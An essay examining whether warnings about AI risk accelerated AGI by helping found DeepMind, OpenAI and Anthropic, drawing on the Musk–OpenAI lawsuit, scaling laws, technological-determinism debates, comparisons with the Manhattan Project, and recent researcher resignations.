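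The dispute is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has warned about it for longer than almost anyone. He founded an institute to work on the problem in 2000, and by 2023 he was calling for a total halt to the development of powerful AI (TIME, 2023). On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped the London company DeepMind find money when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

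Altman was not neutral. Smoking Robot treats his post as a retort, since Yudkowsky had recently been criticising people like Altman. As someone who builds AGI, he also benefits from saying that his best-known critic is partly responsible for it. But other accounts support much of what he said about DeepMind and OpenAI.

### How three companies began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. The investor Peter Thiel paid for an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted. According to LittleSis, Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing. Alton also writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder.

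Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders. But Hagey also notes that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up "the singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. Some of his early influence therefore came from enthusiasm. Enthusiasm and warning are hard to separate, because anyone who warns that a machine could outthink humanity is also saying that somebody could build one. Szilard faced the same difficulty with Einstein's letter, since he could not warn Roosevelt about a bomb without telling him that one might be possible.

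Fear of AI played a more direct part in founding OpenAI. A 2015 meeting brought together people building AI, including Hassabis and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and people worried about it, including Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom. According to the podcast episode *The Scouts*, the two groups had mostly not talked to each other, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. Musk and Altman started OpenAI soon afterwards. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk wanted it to be a nonprofit counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk worked hard to recruit Sutskever, while Hassabis tried to persuade Sutskever that Google was the best place for him.

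In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, which they hoped would take safety more seriously. They were still afraid of the technology once they were in charge of it. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), one of the founders, wrote that something "fiendishly complex" was happening inside AI systems that nobody could fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary".

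OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI. Each group started a competing lab, hoping to make the field safer.

### The lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and another executive of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He had put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

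The case made some of the founders' private emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether they should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". C. P. Snow reasoned the same way in September 1939, when he wanted America to build the bomb before Germany did. The email is good evidence of why Altman wanted to start OpenAI, because he wrote it at the time and only to Musk, but it does not show that he was right to think AI unstoppable.

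The verdict adds little, because the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and according to Michigan Public (2026) it took less than two hours. The Free Press Journal notes that the jury did not find that OpenAI had acted lawfully. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jury and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline for suing depended on facts the jury had settled. According to Fortune (2026), the decision could clear the way for OpenAI to go public.

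### Reasons to think the warnings brought AI forward

A little money can matter a lot when almost nobody else is offering it. Altman recalled in Fortune (2025) that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that pursuing it could ruin a researcher's career. But a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, reports that Thiel invested in 2010 partly because the company was a contrarian bet, and had stopped by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Altman and Thiel could both be right, since by late 2012 many investors had heard of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, but very few respectable scientists said they were trying to build AGI.

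If Thiel's account is correct, DeepMind might have found another investor two or three years later without Yudkowsky's introduction. That would have been a long delay for a small company. The review also says that DeepMind ran short of money after its first few years and sold to Google in 2014 for that reason, so investors were evidently still hard to find.

The field also had few first-rate researchers, and Ord's account of the German bomb suggests how much that can matter. Half the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 emigrated, and Ord thinks the resulting lack of exceptional scientists may have been the main reason a German bomb was impractical. Warnings about AI gave able people a reason to take AGI seriously, and some then went to work on it. This still happens. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, calls AI safety the most important issue of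 our time. Within about a week of the award, BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he was leaving the University of Toronto to join OpenAI.

The best evidence for an earlier date concerns scaling, the discovery that AI systems improve predictably when their builders use more computing power. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published measurements of how a language model's loss, which reflects how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as the computing power *C* used to train it increases. They found that

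loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The same relation held over a very wide range, so a company could estimate in advance how much lower the loss of a much larger model would be. Frisch and Peierls's calculation in 1940 similarly turned a vague possibility into something a government could plan for. Several of the researchers who measured the relation between computing and loss later helped to found Anthropic.

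DeepMind had Google's money, but according to the book review it underestimated scaling in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". So OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of AI, took an important step before the richer rival it was meant to counterbalance. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have taken that step later.

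A simple model gives an idea of how much later. Suppose that without the warnings, the most that anyone would have spent on a single model at a given time was smaller by a factor *F*. Suppose also that the cost of building a model of a given quality falls by a factor *c* each year. The same model then arrives later by

ln *F* / ln *c* years

If builders would have spent a tenth as much, the delay is about 2.1 years if costs fall to a third each year and 3.3 years if they halve. These inputs are invented, and how fast costs fall also depends on how much people invest. But the model shows why even a large difference in early spending might change the date by only a few years.

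Once several companies were competing, each had a reason to hurry. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If fear of AI helped create two of these companies, it also helped create the competition between them.

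### Reasons to think they changed only the builders

Most of the technical advances behind today's AI did not depend on anyone's fear of it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. It got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. They had trained it in less than a week on two graphics chips made for video games. Companies rushed to hire people who could build such networks, and they would have done so without Yudkowsky's warnings.

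In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use, including OpenAI's. Google also had a conversational model by 2021 but was slow to release it, so a product like ChatGPT would probably have appeared within a few years even if OpenAI had never existed.

Scaling was partly a multiple discovery. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published a similar finding in 2017, but Baidu did not use it to build a very large language model at the time. OpenAI's most important contribution may have been its willingness to act on the result. The four-factor formula for reactors was also discovered more than once, and most of its discoverers ignored it.

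Falling costs would have kept making the same step easier. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available in about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If the estimate is right, no company could have built GPT-4 more than about two years earlier with the same methods, regardless of any warnings about AI. But the estimate doesn't show how much later another company would have built it if OpenAI had not.

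Google and Anthropic released models about as good as GPT-4 roughly a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023. If they would have worked at the same speed without OpenAI, its absence would have delayed such a model by about a year. The delay would probably have been longer, though, because Google hurried to respond after ChatGPT showed that such a product would attract enormous numbers of users, and Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, might not have existed at all.

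Chinese laboratories have followed even more closely. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. This short gap suggests that one American company's refusal to build such models probably wouldn't delay them for long now. It is weaker evidence about 2015, because DeepSeek's researchers knew from o1 that the approach worked, much as Soviet physicists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb did.

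On this evidence, the warnings very probably changed who is building advanced AI. They may also have brought large language models forward by one to a few years, mainly by contributing to OpenAI's founding. It is much harder to argue that the models would have come ten or more years later without the warnings, because the 2012 results, the transformer and cheaper chips would have come anyway.

### Is the course of AI already set?

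Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make the much stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They cite discoveries that different people made independently, such as the process for making aluminium that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each found in 1886. They also cite similarities between societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, cities on a street grid, taxes and a standing army, much as the Spanish did.

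Nuclear weapons are their main test case. They argue that nuclear power is easy to give up because coal and gas can replace it, but that nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, since any country that refused it would quickly fall behind. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but answer that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only one generation.

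Barnett and colleagues' nuclear example is weaker than they suggest. About two thirds of the countries that considered nuclear weapons never acquired any they could deliver, and the first bomb depended on a war and on a British calculation. The history supports a narrower claim, that somebody was likely to build a bomb within a few decades. Barnett and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that people can delay a technology. But if people can do that, the argument does not settle whether warnings changed the date of AGI. They would also gain from being believed, since their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

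In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the essay's total determinism, which he says amounts to telling people to join a race because they cannot win against it. He thinks society can still choose which technologies to develop first, so that protective ones arrive before dangerous ones. That requires only some control over the order and timing of inventions.

*Water Above the Ocean* agrees with Mechanize more than most people do, and argues that how a society produces things largely determines what kind of society it is. Growing rice, for example, requires irrigation that somebody has to pay for and control. But *Water Above the Ocean* also points out that Mechanize's essay argues at length that automation is inevitable and spends only a paragraph and a half, with no evidence, on whether the result will be good, even though an inevitable technology can still be a disaster.

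Barak takes a position between these. He expects AGI to become steadily cheaper to build, and thinks a pause would probably make little difference in the long run. A pause might mean that several companies or countries reach AGI at about the same time. But he also writes that it wasn't inevitable that there would be more than 3,000 thermonuclear missiles ready to launch, or only nine nuclear-armed countries. He thinks the first people to build a technology can strongly affect how everyone uses it, so the word "only" in "only who builds it" may be misleading.

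### How similar are the two cases?

| | The atomic bomb | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | A government at war | Investors and technology companies, mostly in peacetime |
| What half a project was worth | Almost nothing | A product to sell |
| Could experts predict the result? | Roughly, from physics | Only in part |
| Who could go on alone | In 1942, probably only the United States | By the 2020s, several companies in at least two countries |
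| The decisive moment | October 1941 to September 1942 | No single one |
| What the early warnings contained | A danger (Einstein), then a calculation (Frisch and Peierls) | A danger, but no method |

The most important difference from the bomb may be how the work is funded. Roosevelt had to spend almost two billion dollars before he had anything he could use. An AI company can train a modest model, sell it, and use the result to raise money for a larger one. Once customers want one model, investors can fund the next without believing in AGI. A few frightened or excited backers could therefore make the most difference in the early years, when DeepMind and OpenAI had little to sell.

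Experts disagreed about the feasibility of both the bomb and AI, but physicists could calculate a critical mass with pen and paper before anyone had made plutonium. Barak thinks AI is much harder to predict, and that surveys of researchers' opinions can make forecasts seem more precise than they are. Scaling laws help, but they predict a model's loss much better than its abilities. A company often has to build a model to learn what it can do, and because the result is usually public, its competitors learn this too.

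More groups can build AI on their own today than could build a bomb in 1941. If the leading company had stopped in 2025, its rivals would still have had their own models, chips and researchers, so AGI would have been delayed by little more than the leader's head start over the second-place company. The United States was years ahead of anyone else in 1941, which is why British pressure on Vannevar Bush could matter so much.

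No decision about AI closely resembles Roosevelt's in October 1941. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 and the founding of OpenAI in 2015 each involved a few people and mattered a great deal, but neither committed anyone to a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. OpenAI's decision to bet on scaling comes closest. Its leaders, like Bush, acted on a calculation that others had taken less seriously, but they did not need a president's approval or a factory complex. They could start with a fairly cheap experiment and spend more when it worked.

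Ord warns against taking the comparison too far. He wrote in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war and that AI is not a weapon, so he hoped there would be less of an arms race. He also expected companies and perhaps open academic projects to fill the role that national programmes had with the bomb. He suggests treating the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a journey "in a nearby land", not as a map.

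He was right about the companies, but his hope that there would be less of a race looks weaker now. In September 2026, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products could be catastrophic and then say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. The other difference, that AI is not a weapon, does not settle how dangerous it is. Barak notes that making a self-driving car more capable also makes it safer, but he finds it unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in areas such as hacking. AI's many peaceful uses also give more people a reason to build it.

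Ord adds that how sudden a technology seems can depend on the measure. Plutonium is about two million times as explosive per kilogram as the best earlier explosive. There was no such jump per dollar, since one more Nagasaki-type bomb probably still cost more than TNT with the same explosive power. AI might likewise seem to arrive suddenly by one measure and gradually by another. People who ask whether warnings changed the date of AGI therefore need to say which measure they mean.

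### Imagined races

Belfield feared that people who worry about AI would repeat the atomic scientists' mistake of racing a rival that was hardly trying. His second example, in *Are you really in a race?*, is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961. A new estimate in June 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had worked seventy-hour weeks to close the supposed gap. Belfield thinks this mistake brought the American missile build-up forward by about five years.

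He imagined a similar "AGI gap". People concerned about safety would come to believe that a careless opponent, most likely China, had more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first. They would then campaign for an American project costing about 0.4% of national output a year, or $84 billion when he wrote in 2022. If China was not racing, the main result would be that a dangerous technology arrived sooner, before anyone had made it safe.

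Belfield first advises finding out whether a rival is racing, for example by tracking who owns large numbers of chips, what governments spend, and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. He also warns against secrecy. The government classified the 1961 missile estimate above Top Secret, which helped the myth survive. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, officials threatened to deport him if he told anyone why. Finally, Belfield urges experts not to give up their power too easily. When a reader asked what he meant, he said they should not join a race merely because they think nobody can prevent it.

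He chose examples of exaggerated fears and acknowledged errors in the other direction, such as an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. Today's commercial race is also much easier to verify than a secret German programme was, because the companies sell their models and anyone can compare them. The companies already spend more on data centres than Belfield's imagined government project would have cost, without any equivalent of Einstein's letter.

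Belfield's warning fits the founding of OpenAI better. In 2015 Altman and Musk feared that Google would reach AGI first and control it. The fear was reasonable, since Google had strong researchers and a lot of money, but in 2019 Google's own laboratory was still sceptical of the approach that made OpenAI famous. Like the British physicists of 1940, Altman and Musk may have overestimated how fast their rival was moving, and ended up speeding it up. The warning could also apply to governments, or to models that companies keep secret, since outsiders cannot easily check those.

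### Should worried people leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asks safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies. He writes that he ignored colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and changed his mind when ChatGPT came out. He rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. He compares the situation to 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control and the plan failed because neither side would leave the race first.

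This amounts to withholding labour, which makes sense only if it matters who works at the companies. If skilled people are scarce, losing them slows the companies down. If they are easy to replace, the date stays the same, but those who leave can do useful work elsewhere. Bengio would like some of them to join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany have together promised more than $200 million for its work.

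Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, in which he said that neither company was acting responsibly. Like Szilard, Coxon had helped to build the technology he was warning about. About two weeks earlier, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.

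Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that other important members of Anthropic's staff publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, but did not resign. Bengio quotes Coxon's explanation that many colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Belfield describes something similar in 1949, when Oppenheimer, Fermi, James Conant and Hans Bethe strongly opposed the hydrogen bomb but continued to take part in the programme after Truman overruled them.

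There are good reasons to stay on a dangerous project as well as fatalistic ones. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might, in theory, set off a reaction that would burn the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously and told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The physicists did more calculations, which a less careful group might have skipped, and satisfied themselves that it could not happen.

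But Ord doubts that a small group working in secret, on a weapon its country badly wanted, should have made that judgement for everyone. In a 1954 test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, three times what Los Alamos scientists expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Careful insiders are valuable, but outsiders should also be able to check their work. Benton moved to METR after working as an insider, and now does this outside checking.

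A mass departure of researchers might still slow the AI companies today, but it will probably have less effect over time. Philip Morrison argued that individual scientists were no longer vital once a bomb project had reached its industrial stage. AI may reach a similar stage for a different reason. Benton writes that the companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves. If they succeed, they will need fewer human researchers, and a researcher's refusal to work will have less effect.

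### What evidence would settle it?

Records of early fundraising would be the most helpful evidence on this question. If other investors were ready to back DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015 for purely commercial reasons, Yudkowsky and Musk changed only who got the money. If the founders approached many investors and only those frightened of AI or enthusiastic about it agreed, the warnings probably changed the date. The emails in Musk's lawsuit show much more about what the founders wanted than about who else would have funded them.

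Historians could also trace, as Ord did for the bomb, when each AI laboratory reached each important idea and what its researchers had already read. If Google, Meta or Baidu had plans for very large language models before OpenAI's 2020 results, that would suggest OpenAI made little difference to the date. If those plans appeared only afterwards, OpenAI probably made a large difference. This method requires the groups to be reasonably independent, but AI researchers change employers and read each other's papers even more freely than physicists did in 1939.

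Spending on large models provides another test. If it rose steadily as chips became cheaper, and stayed on the same trend after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the timing probably depended on cost. A sudden jump soon after ChatGPT would suggest that one company's product led everyone else to build sooner.

Bengio's appeal might eventually produce the most direct evidence. If many safety-minded researchers leave one company and few leave its rivals, outsiders can see whether that company falls behind and whether its models become less safe. If it slows down, such researchers can still affect when AI is built. If it keeps pace but has more accidents, they mainly affect how carefully others build it.
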